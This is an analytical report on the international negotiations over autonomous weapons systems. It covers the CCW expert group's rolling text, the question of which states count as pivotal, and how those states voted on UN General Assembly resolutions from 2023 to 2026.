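# State Support and the Success of Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapons

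## What is being negotiated on autonomous weapons, and what would count as success?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed international rules for such weapons since 2013, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, but have not agreed on a treaty. Many of the diplomats involved think no rule will succeed without the support of the states most likely to build and use AWS. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of success, which varies widely between delegations.

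### The weapons

Whether a weapon is an AWS depends on what it does after activation. A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS if a person chooses each target, however advanced the drone. A weapon can be an AWS without artificial intelligence (AI), since a sensor and a stored target profile can be enough. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a news explainer, an AWS differs from other weapons because its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

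Some of these weapons have been in use for decades. Close-in weapon systems on warships, for example, are guns that detect incoming missiles and fire on them without a person approving each burst. Newer cases are harder to classify. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes "last-mile" drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which AI takes over the steering on the final approach. Such a drone meets the definition if the software may choose among whatever tanks it finds, but not if the pilot has picked out a particular tank and the software only follows it, because a human has then selected the target.

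### The Geneva talks

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. Its main text holds general provisions, and separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The protocols build on two rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Armed forces may not attack indiscriminately, and they may not use weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The five protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after the fighting. A state binds itself to each protocol separately. A treaty on AWS could become another protocol or stand alone. Either way, it would add to existing law, because IHL already applies to AWS.

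The convention has 128 parties, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. They meet every year, hold a larger review conference roughly every five years, and decide by consensus. A decision is adopted if no party formally objects, so any one party can block it.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, the usual term in UN documents. Despite the group's name, the delegates speak for their governments. States outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. The group's mandate from 2024 to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Elements" are building blocks, less than a draft treaty. Because the mandate left the nature of the instrument open, states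 that want a treaty and states that oppose one could work on the same document.

That document was the "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed in 2024 and revised over repeated readings by delegations. It recorded wording on which they had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under two clarifications, a system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets or if its users employ it only to damage objects. Another clause leaves room to exempt certain types later.

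Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, quotes a version from the chair that refers to "a human operating the system". The December text refers instead to an operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks", which arguably makes it plainer that a weapon stays in the category if a person flies the vehicle but plays no part in choosing the target. Both wordings exclude software that recommends targets to a human commander. This is a large exclusion, and a backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives as its example the AI-enabled decision-support tools that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

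### Ban some, regulate the rest

According to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac, September 2025), a growing number of states favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban the types and uses of AWS that are unlawful in all circumstances and limit all others. The December 2025 draft follows this pattern. It would ban the use of AWS that are inherently indiscriminate, and of AWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. For all other AWS, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to exercise it. Commanders should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should be able to deactivate the system in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The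 system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance through machine learning in the field.

The harder argument is over what the ban should cover. Much of the draft's list restates existing law, because using a weapon that nobody could use in compliance with IHL is already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, wants to add new obligations. Its working paper for the group's last session, ICRC (2026), recommends a ban on AWS that people design or use to target humans directly. It would also limit other AWS to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a house that soldiers happen to occupy. Soldiers are ordinarily lawful targets, so an AWS that attacked only soldiers might satisfy IHL and still fall under the ICRC's ban. Blanchard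 and Goussac point out that the two-tier structure suits both an instrument that restates existing law and one that changes it. Agreement on the structure is therefore little indication of how much any military would have to give up.

### New York and the summits

All 193 UN members belong to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Unlike the CCW, it can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. Its discussions of AWS also cover more than the CCW's, including human rights, unintended escalation and proliferation. Supporters of a treaty value the committee partly as a way to put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva.

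Governments also meet at voluntary summits. The best known is the Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands first hosted in 2023. Its hosts decide whom to invite (Russia was not invited in 2023 or 2024), and it cannot make law. It can produce shared principles and declarations, which have so far been general. In the 2024 Blueprint for Action, participants affirmed that military uses of AI must comply with international law, but they committed only to keep discussing measures. The United States runs a similar initiative around its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy, and only states that endorse the declaration can attend its meetings.

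### From 2013 to 2026

The first warnings came from outside disarmament bodies. A UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions raised the risks of lethal robots in 2010, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". In 2013 the next rapporteur, Christoph Heyns, urged states to adopt national moratoriums. Later that year, at Brazil and France's suggestion, the CCW parties agreed to hold expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016 and led to the GGE. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies to AWS and that humans remain responsible for using them. It could not agree on whether to turn the principles into a treaty, a declaration or a clarification of existing law.

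Impatient states then took part of the debate to New York. Austria led 70 states in a joint statement at the General Assembly in 2022, and the Assembly passed its first resolution on AWS in 2023. In 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The GGE completed its set of elements in September 2026. In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Guterres's deadline is about to pass without a treaty.

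### Process, output and outcome

The president of the conference called that November decision a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. They disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Blanchard and Goussac's SIPRI report helps sort this out by separating process, output and outcome. The process is the forum, its rules of procedure, the participants and the questions they take up. Outputs are what the process produces, such as treaties, codes of conduct and political statements. Outcomes are the later effects, such as an army deciding not to use a type of AWS, less harm to civilians, or an informal norm that nobody planned.

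Some of the officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought the GGE's discussions had already influenced national positions on developing and buying AWS, well before the group had finished its text. Not every government wants restraint. The report's examples of possible outcomes include freedom to go on developing weapons within existing law, and a government that values that freedom could be content with a decade of talks and no treaty. Those that do want restraint disagree about whether a weak text would help. Some interviewees would accept almost any output as a step towards the next one. Others feared that reluctant states would point to a weak text as proof that they had done their duty, and one called a ban limited to "non-existent" AWS unacceptable.

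These views come from confidential interviews with non-governmental organisations and with state representatives from all five of the UN's regional groups. The report also draws on policy documents, official statements and earlier research. Confidentiality probably made interviewees somewhat more candid, for example about differences between foreign and defence ministries. But because of it, readers cannot tell which governments hold which view, and the report mostly refers to "some" or "many" interviewees without giving numbers. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the work, and the interviews took place before the decisions of autumn 2026.

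Blanchard and Goussac's study was designed to record what policymakers believe. Its finding that interviewees regard the support of likely AWS users as essential is good evidence of how diplomats think. Its main limit is that it does not measure whether rules with that support restrain armies more than rules without it.

### Four tests

For that question, "success" has to be broken into parts that someone could check one at a time:

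1. Adoption: whether the forum adopts the output under its own rules. In the CCW it is enough that nobody objects. The First Committee needs a majority, and a conference outside the UN sets its own threshold.
2. Strictness and precision: how much the output requires states to change, and how exactly it says so. Legal force counts here, but so does novelty. A binding protocol that merely repeated IHL would score poorly.
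3. Acceptance: how many states accept the output, and which ones. Breadth lends a rule legitimacy. Yet a treaty with 150 parties that never meant to build AWS is a different thing from one with 20 parties that include the main manufacturers.
4. Conduct: whether armed forces develop, buy or use AWS differently because of the output. This is the hardest to establish. Public information does not always show how far a human was involved in a given attack, as Anews notes, and a state that had no plans for AWS can obey a ban at no cost, so compliance alone proves little.

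The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, which in den Bosch called "a monumental result", but the text had become less strict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to stress the losses, but the December 2025 draft did contain passages on design, development and ethics. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, Russia's delegate welcomes the consensus, while Austria's calls the level of ambition "quite below our expectations". There is no result to report on governments'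 conduct, since the text is not binding and they have had only three months to act on it.

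## Which states are treated as pivotal, and on what grounds?

SIPRI's interviewees thought the support of certain states was essential. These states are called "major military powers" or "militarily advanced states", among other terms, and people who use these terms do not always say which states they mean. The states that have been named are China, India, Russia and the United States. The claim that no rule can succeed without certain states is hard to test without knowing which states those are and why their support should count for more than that of others.

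### Lists that do not match

Other sources name other states. Le Poidevin's Reuters report, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), refers to "major arms producers" and gives the United States and Russia as examples. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds China as a third power that resists binding rules. *Killer Robots*, an article by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers stalling the Geneva talks. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a summary of a New York Times report, focuses on investment and puts the United States and China at the centre of an arms race that also includes Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran.

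The longest list comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty. *The Political Landscape* (2025), its guide to national positions, counts 12 opponents of a binding treaty: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Every list of pivotal states includes the United States and Russia. China is prominent among the states that build AWS, but CIVICUS and the Future of Life Institute leave it out of their lists of opponents, probably because it has said it could accept a treaty on some AWS. Ukraine and Iran are listed only as investors, and South Korea and the United Kingdom only as opponents.

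A particular state's support may matter for at least five reasons. The state may develop or use AWS, export them, or be able to block a decision. Its practice may carry extra weight in forming customary law, or other governments may follow its example. Many states qualify on one of these grounds but hardly at all on the others.

### Developing and using AWS

A rule meant to change what armies do has to reach the armies that have the weapons. Most of SIPRI's interviewees seem to have had this ground in mind when treating states as pivotal, but it is hard to apply because governments disclose little about how their weapons work in combat.

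According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone on a battlefield. Often-cited cases include the alleged hunting of Libyan National Army fighters in 2020 with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and Israel's use of Lavender, an AI-assisted system, to identify suspected members of Hamas. States and manufacturers have been unwilling to say whether either system operated fully autonomously. Lavender may also be a decision-support tool, which the GGE's draft definition excludes.

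There is much less doubt that AWS are used against objects. According to ICRC (2026), a paper on AWS and IHL, armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC adds that limits on where and against what they may be used are loosening. Many navies therefore already use AWS, although few diplomats would call all of them pivotal. Which states are pivotal depends largely on the rule being proposed. A ban on AWS that target people would have very little effect on a navy whose only AWS shoot down missiles, but limits on drones that choose their own targets near the front line would matter a great deal to Ukraine and Russia.

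Newer programmes attract the most attention. The US Defense Department's Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, and Harici puts the administration's more recent request for autonomous systems at over $13 billion. World Trade Scanner's *AI Controlled Drones Boom in World Market* reports that China is developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks, and quotes two US officials describing Chinese and Russian experiments with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself. It is unclear which country is ahead, because budgets are classified and many programmes are still in research. US officials also have some interest in stressing their rivals' progress while they are asking for money.

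According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, Israel develops, tests, produces and uses autonomous weapons systems, and India has begun to invest in them through partnerships with manufacturers such as Adani. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov has reportedly developed systems that have already been used in combat.

Ukraine has a strong claim to be on any list of users of autonomous weapons, but it is not among the four states named in SIPRI's report. Its deputy defence minister has described autonomy as "partially implemented" in some devices, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace*. Ukrainian forces also recently captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems, though people may have steered the machines. Small Wars Journal cites a Ukrainian test as a sign that weapons that make the final decision to use force may be emerging "in limited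 and contested form".

### Exporting them

Exporting states have some control over who else gets a weapon. If one accepted a rule and stopped selling, it would restrain buyers that had never accepted the rule. None of the lists above uses exports as its criterion, which is a gap.

Israel has sold the Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters it detects, to buyers including China and India. The United States supplies allied navies with Phalanx, a close-in gun for warships. Türkiye is treated as pivotal mainly because of the Kargu-2. The case for Iran is weaker, despite its prominence in drone warfare. It supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones, but the basic model flies to coordinates a person entered beforehand, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

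### Blocking a decision

The CCW's consensus rule formally makes Luxembourg as pivotal as Russia, but some states are much readier to object. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes a Human Rights Watch official accusing "some states" of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* blames "a handful of major military powers" without naming them.

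The arguments over wording are a better guide to which states might be pivotal. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the GGE's definition in 2025, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify targets as well as select and engage them, which most other states thought too narrow. The December 2025 draft includes both "lethal" and "identify". Singapore is on none of the lists of pivotal states, but the draft has the wording it preferred.

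Whether a state can block a policy also depends on the forum. Iran and North Korea cannot block one in the CCW because they are not parties to it, and no state can block a resolution alone in the First Committee.

### Extra weight in customary law

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Unlike a treaty, it can bind a state that never signed anything. If enough states joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and acted on it, its rules might eventually become custom and bind the United States or Russia even if neither had joined. Whether this could happen over their objections depends partly on the International Court of Justice's 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, which said that the state practice behind a new customary rule should include that of "States whose interests are specially affected."

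In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along an equidistance line, every point of which is equally far from the two coasts. A 1958 convention used this method, and they argued that it had become customary international law and so bound West Germany, which had not ratified the convention. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, disagreed and found the convention's 39 ratifications too few. It held that a treaty rule could become custom, even quickly, but only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected".

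The Court did not define "specially affected". The meaning was fairly clear in a case about the seabed, because a landlocked state has no continental shelf to divide, so its ratification is weak evidence of what coastal states accept. The meaning is much less clear for weapons, which affect both the armies that have them and the people they are fired at.

The US government has emphasised military powers. When the ICJ was considering the legality of nuclear weapons in 1995, the US argued that customary law could not form over the objection of the nuclear-armed states, since their interests were the most specially affected. The Court did not expressly adopt this argument, and two dissenting judges criticised it for failing to treat every state as specially affected. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the US Defense Department again gave special weight to states with a "distinctive history" in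 the matter at issue.

The main scholarly challenge comes from the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller. In *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (American Journal of International Law, 2018), he points out that neither the ICJ nor legal scholars had systematically worked out what makes a state specially affected. He concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states in the Global South significant power over custom. In *New Essay*, a 2017 Opinio Juris blog post announcing the article, he called the US approach "fatally flawed" and predicted that the United States would never accept the consequences of a coherent approach.

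Some of the precedents he collects do treat states on the receiving end as specially affected. In a 1974 fisheries case, one dissenting judge relied on protests from states whose interests were threatened by other countries' fishing claims. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL counts both states that need humanitarian aid and states that provide it as specially affected. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, likewise argues that the Global South could turn the doctrine against the powers that have invoked it. Neither author's case depends on AWS, but the same reasoning implies that if Türkiye is specially affected because its drone was in Libya, Libya is too.

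Lawyers still disagree about how much weight specially affected status carries. *Beyond Headcounts* (Lashkevich, 2025), published by Völkerrechtsblog, describes two extremes. At one, a rule cannot become customary law if the important actors reject it, which gives them something close to a veto. At the other, every state's practice counts equally, an approach the article attributes to the ICRC's study. That study did count the states developing blinding lasers as specially affected by a ban on them, but it also held that all states' practice must be considered because any state can suffer from a weapon. Its chapter on these lasers, *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), concludes that the CCW's 1995 ban became customary law within a short time.

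Lashkevich proposes a middle position that would give extra weight to states with sustained experience of the activity in question, provided that they are open about their legal views and that several of them share the same view. No single state would have a veto, but a rule that several such states openly rejected would not yet be general custom. The openness condition could be awkward for autonomous weapons, because a government that will not say whether its weapons choose their own targets has a weaker claim to extra weight as an experienced user.

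A state that lost this argument might still be exempt under the separate doctrine of the "persistent objector", which holds that a customary rule does not bind a state that has objected to it from the start and has kept objecting.

### Influence over other governments

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how international norms spread. Campaigners first persuade individual governments. Once roughly a third of states have adopted a norm, others tend to follow quickly, often with little pressure at home, because they care about their standing among other states. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade.

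Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's main goal is compromised without it, and which states are critical varies from issue to issue. In the campaign against landmines, a state that neither made nor used mines was not critical. France and Britain both produced them, and their decision to support a ban in 1997 may have helped to set off the cascade. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as with South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the mine ban influenced other governments, especially in Africa. Finnemore and Sikkink do not require unanimity among critical states, since the norm against mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

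Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point and could not predict when one would. This makes it easy to look back at a successful treaty and call whichever large producer joined early "critical". Petrova, a political scientist who studied the bans on mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can even take off because great powers oppose them.

Britain and France are plausible candidates for pivotal states on autonomous weapons. Both have advanced arms industries. Both also backed opening negotiations in November 2026, though neither committed to a binding result, according to a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting (Moise 2026, *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*). The Future of Life Institute had counted Britain as an opponent of a treaty the year before. A British decision to support a binding treaty would probably be the closest parallel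 to 1997.

### How the list changes

The table compares eleven states on the five grounds. The last two columns are judgements, because no court has ruled on which states are specially affected by AWS and nobody can reliably identify a critical state in advance.

| State | Develops or uses AWS | Exports AWS | Can block in the CCW | Special weight in custom | Others might follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
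| United States | Large programmes, ship defences | Yes | Yes | Claims it | Some allies |
| Russia | Programmes, reported combat use | Unclear | Yes | Strong case, as a combatant | Few |
| China | Programmes, including drone swarms | Unclear | Yes | Good case, as a developer | Possibly |
| India | Early programmes | Unclear | Yes | Possible | Possibly |
| Israel | Develops and uses | Yes | Yes | Strong case, as a user | Few |
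| Ukraine | Partial autonomy in combat | Unclear | Yes | Strong case, as user and target | Possibly |
| Türkiye | Kargu-2, alleged use in Libya | Yes | Yes | Possible | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Ship defences | Unclear | Yes | Possible | Likely |
| France | Ship defences | Unclear | Yes | Possible | Likely |
| South Korea | Sentry guns for its northern border | Unclear | Yes | Possible | Unclear |
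| Iran | Reported investment | Doubtful | No | Possible | Few |

Only the United States has a reasonable claim to be pivotal on every ground. India's place among the four states SIPRI names owes more to its size and its position in the talks than to any known use of AWS. Britain and France look secondary as users of these weapons in combat, but important as states whose change of position would influence others. Ukraine has less obvious influence over other governments' policies, but its battlefield practice may do as much as any diplomatic proposal to settle what counts as normal.

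### Cheap drones and a longer list

Treating only a few great powers as pivotal made more sense when advanced weapons were expensive. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, divides autonomous weapons into three categories by cost and sophistication. "Boutique" systems are complex weapons for attacking well-defined targets, such as part of an opponent's nuclear deterrent. They are the most destabilising and are unlikely to spread beyond the wealthiest states. "Military off-the-shelf" systems are on sale to anyone with enough money, including armed groups. The cheapest category, the "minimum viable product", is a homemade weapon built from commercial hardware and software.

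A handful of governments could decide whether a policy on boutique weapons succeeds. For homemade weapons, no list of pivotal states would be complete, because armed groups, which cannot join a treaty, can get the parts and expertise. RUSI's researchers found that homemade weapons were fragile and individually no great threat to a modern military, but thought that large numbers could cause trouble even for Western forces. They also judged that advanced conventional weapons still outperformed many autonomous weapons, and that this might change.

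The war in Ukraine has since shown how quickly armies can adopt cheap drones. Vision of Humanity counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. Since 2018 Ukraine has accounted for almost half of the total and Russia for 30.6%. These figures include remotely piloted drones, so they don't measure autonomy, but they do show how many aircraft might become AWS if software chose the targets. That change would be much easier for an army that already flies thousands of drones than for one that has none.

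Any list of the states most likely to acquire autonomous weapons is a forecast, and it may be out of date before a treaty is in force. A treaty joined by today's four or five leading developers would not bind the next twenty. It might slow them down if the leading developers also agreed to limit exports, but export limits would do little to control weapons that people can assemble from civilian parts.

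### Should likely users have more say?

Some of SIPRI's interviewees were uneasy about this approach. They warned against giving a small group of military powers an outsized influence on the development of IHL, and some saw the group's poor record of complying with it as a further reason for caution. Critics can cite Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which refers to the organisation's earlier documentation of Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and the risks to civilians there. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, criticising the United States, told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that a sole focus on "maximum lethality" was incompatible with protecting civilians. The article also cites a US missile strike that killed 155 children and staff at a school in Iran.

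Giving governments that build AWS more say over the rules also creates an incentive problem, because governments that hold back lose influence.

One argument for treating likely users of autonomous weapons as pivotal is that a rule does most good when it binds them, since other states give up little by accepting it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a related point in February 2026, after China, Israel, Russia and the United States had declined to sign a declaration at that year's REAIM summit. He warned that negotiations risk "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", as quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

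The reply is right about whose conduct has to change, but that doesn't mean the same governments should decide the rule's content. A rule can be aimed at Russia without Russia having drafted it. The critics' point about past violations also counts somewhat against the reply. If a government breaks IHL rules it has already accepted, its signature on a new one is worth less, and there is less reason to weaken the text to get it. How much less probably depends on the state. A government with military lawyers, a free press and courts that can hear complaints is more likely to feel bound by what it signs, and the states that officials call pivotal include governments with and without these checks.

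## What forms can support take, and how have the pivotal states voted?

Diplomats who call the support of the major military powers essential sometimes mean something other than a signed treaty. In SIPRI's report, Blanchard and Goussac write that the support their interviewees want from these states can be formal or informal, and active or passive. They give examples but do not define the four terms, so the definitions here are the simplest that fit those examples. Support is formal if a state gives it through an official procedure, such as a vote, a ratification or a decision by consensus, and informal if the state gives it another way, for instance through national policy. It is active if the state does something in favour of a rule, and passive if the state merely declines to obstruct it.

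| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Voting for a resolution; joining a treaty | Not objecting to a consensus decision; abstaining instead of voting no |
| Informal | Adopting a national policy that follows the rule; endorsing the rule in public | Staying outside a treaty without lobbying other governments against it |

All of Blanchard and Goussac's examples belong in the top row. Voting in favour and adhering to a treaty are active support. Joining consensus is passive, because a state joins by not objecting. They also count "abstaining from voting against a policy output or breaking consensus", which is passive too. Two of their cases come from earlier treaties. Britain gave active support in 2008 when it backed the draft Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States gave passive support in 1997 when it withdrew its proposed changes to the draft mine-ban treaty. This made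 it easier for others to adopt the text, although the United States never joined the treaty.

The grid sorts support by type and is a poor guide to how much it commits a state to. Voting for a General Assembly resolution is in the same cell as joining a treaty, although the vote creates no legal obligations and the treaty may create dozens. The value of passive support also depends on the forum. A state that stays silent in the CCW gives up a veto, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly, whose rules count abstaining states as not voting. Seven states abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AWS, which passed by 164 votes to 6 and would still have passed easily if all seven had voted no.

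### Borderline acts

A government may abstain because it wants less than the text offers or because it wants more. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript, records New Zealand abstaining on a resolution about the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva. New Zealand's delegate said the abstention reflected "our disappointment" that the body had again failed to negotiate anything. A vote tally would group New Zealand with governments that were satisfied with that failure.

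A state can also join consensus on a text while distancing itself from part of it. At the same meeting, Russia explained its position on a resolution about a special Assembly session on disarmament. It had joined consensus on the previous year's version but declared that it did not consider itself bound by one paragraph. In 2025 it abstained in a separate vote on that paragraph, then let the committee adopt the whole text without a vote. On the grid, this is formal, passive support for everything except that paragraph.

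In the third case, a state votes yes and then narrows its support. Delegations may explain their votes without changing the count. For the 2025 AWS resolution, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists explanations from China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, and a joint one that the United Kingdom delivered for a group of states. Because Assembly resolutions are not binding, an explanation is often better evidence than the vote of what a government accepts. Explanations would also matter in any legal dispute over whether a rule on AWS has become customary law, because they record what states said they were agreeing to.

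Separate votes on paragraphs also show where objections lie. In 2025 the full Assembly voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the AWS resolution. The third operative paragraph, which called on CCW parties to complete their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", drew the fewest yes votes and the most noes. It passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, twice as many as on the whole text. Twenty fewer states voted on the paragraph than on the resolution, so absences account for some of the difference in yes votes. Still, several governments evidently supported the resolution as a whole but not its reference to future negotiations.

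### Four years of totals

The Assembly's First Committee votes on each disarmament text in late October or early November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, usually confirms the result in December. Reports often mix the two sets of figures. The table lists each result as votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year and resolution | First Committee | Plenary | What the Assembly decided |
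|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | To ask the Secretary-General for a report |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | To hold open consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | To encourage further exchanges and urge the CCW to finish its elements |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | None reported by 5 December | To call for negotiations on rules (committee text) |

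The 2023 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024). The 2024 committee result comes from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, and the plenary result from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The 2025 plenary result comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story, describes the 2026 vote as the General Assembly's, but the date, 29 October, shows that it was the committee's. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) reports that the plenary is expected to take up another of that session's texts in early December, so the plenary vote on AWS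 is probably soon.

Mixing committee and plenary totals produces false trends. After the 2024 plenary, Human Rights Watch spoke of "wide and growing" support, and the plenary yes vote had risen from 152 to 166. But the committee yes vote had fallen slightly, from 164 to 161. The 2023 plenary figure was low largely because ten fewer states voted there than in committee. In 2024, attendance instead raised the plenary total. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes in the plenary, which accounts for the whole rise from 161 in committee.

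In each of the four years, between 91% and 93% of the states that voted in committee supported these resolutions, but the Assembly's decisions and the states opposing them have changed.

The decisions have varied in strength. The first produced a report, for which the Secretary-General received 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025 but not to treaty talks, which Human Rights Watch attributed to fierce resistance from a few governments, above all Washington. The third did not mandate another round of consultations, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "modest". In 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations on rules, and yes votes rose by seven. That is some evidence that the earlier majorities did not depend on weak texts, though a call for "rules" leaves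 open whether they would be binding.

### How eight states voted

UN press summaries generally name only the states that vote no or abstain. In the table below, "Yes*" marks a state that was on neither list. It either voted yes or did not vote, and yes is much more likely because these states vote regularly. For 2024, the United Nations named only the three states that voted no. For 2026, AFP named all five states that voted no but only three of the nine that abstained. "Not no" means that a state did not vote no but may have abstained. The first three columns show plenary votes and the fourth shows the committee vote.

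| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Not no | Abstained | Abstained | None known | In favour, on conditions |
| India | No | Not no | Yes* | Not no | Dropped its no by 2024 | "Premature" |
| Israel | Abstained | Not no | No | No | Moved to no in 2025 | Existing law is enough |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | None | Against |
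| South Korea | Yes* | Not no | Yes* | Not no | None known | Prefers a non-binding text |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Not no | Abstained | Not no | None known | Prefers a non-binding text |
| United Kingdom | Yes* | Not no | Yes* | Not no | None known | Prefers a non-binding text |
| United States | Yes* | Not no | No | No | Moved to no in 2025 | Against |

Three of the eight pivotal states have changed their votes. India voted against the first resolution and has not voted against one since. Israel and the United States did not vote no in December 2024, but both did a year later.

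The obvious explanation for the American move is the change of president, and related votes support it. Since 2024 the Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for the first and against the second, on the grounds that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". Klare connects this to President Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI. On this account, the AWS vote reflected a general policy against international rules on AI and had little to do with the wording of the AWS text. The United States may also have disliked the phrase about future negotiations, but that can't be the whole reason, because it also objected to the second military-AI resolution, which only set up three days of informal discussion.

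The United States had not changed its view of a treaty. It opposed a negotiating mandate both in 2024, when it did not vote against the resolution, and in 2026, when it did. But its switch to voting no changed the bargaining. While it might still have voted yes or abstained, the sponsors had a reason to keep the text mild. Once it was voting no anyway, they had less to lose by calling for negotiations, which the committee did in 2026.

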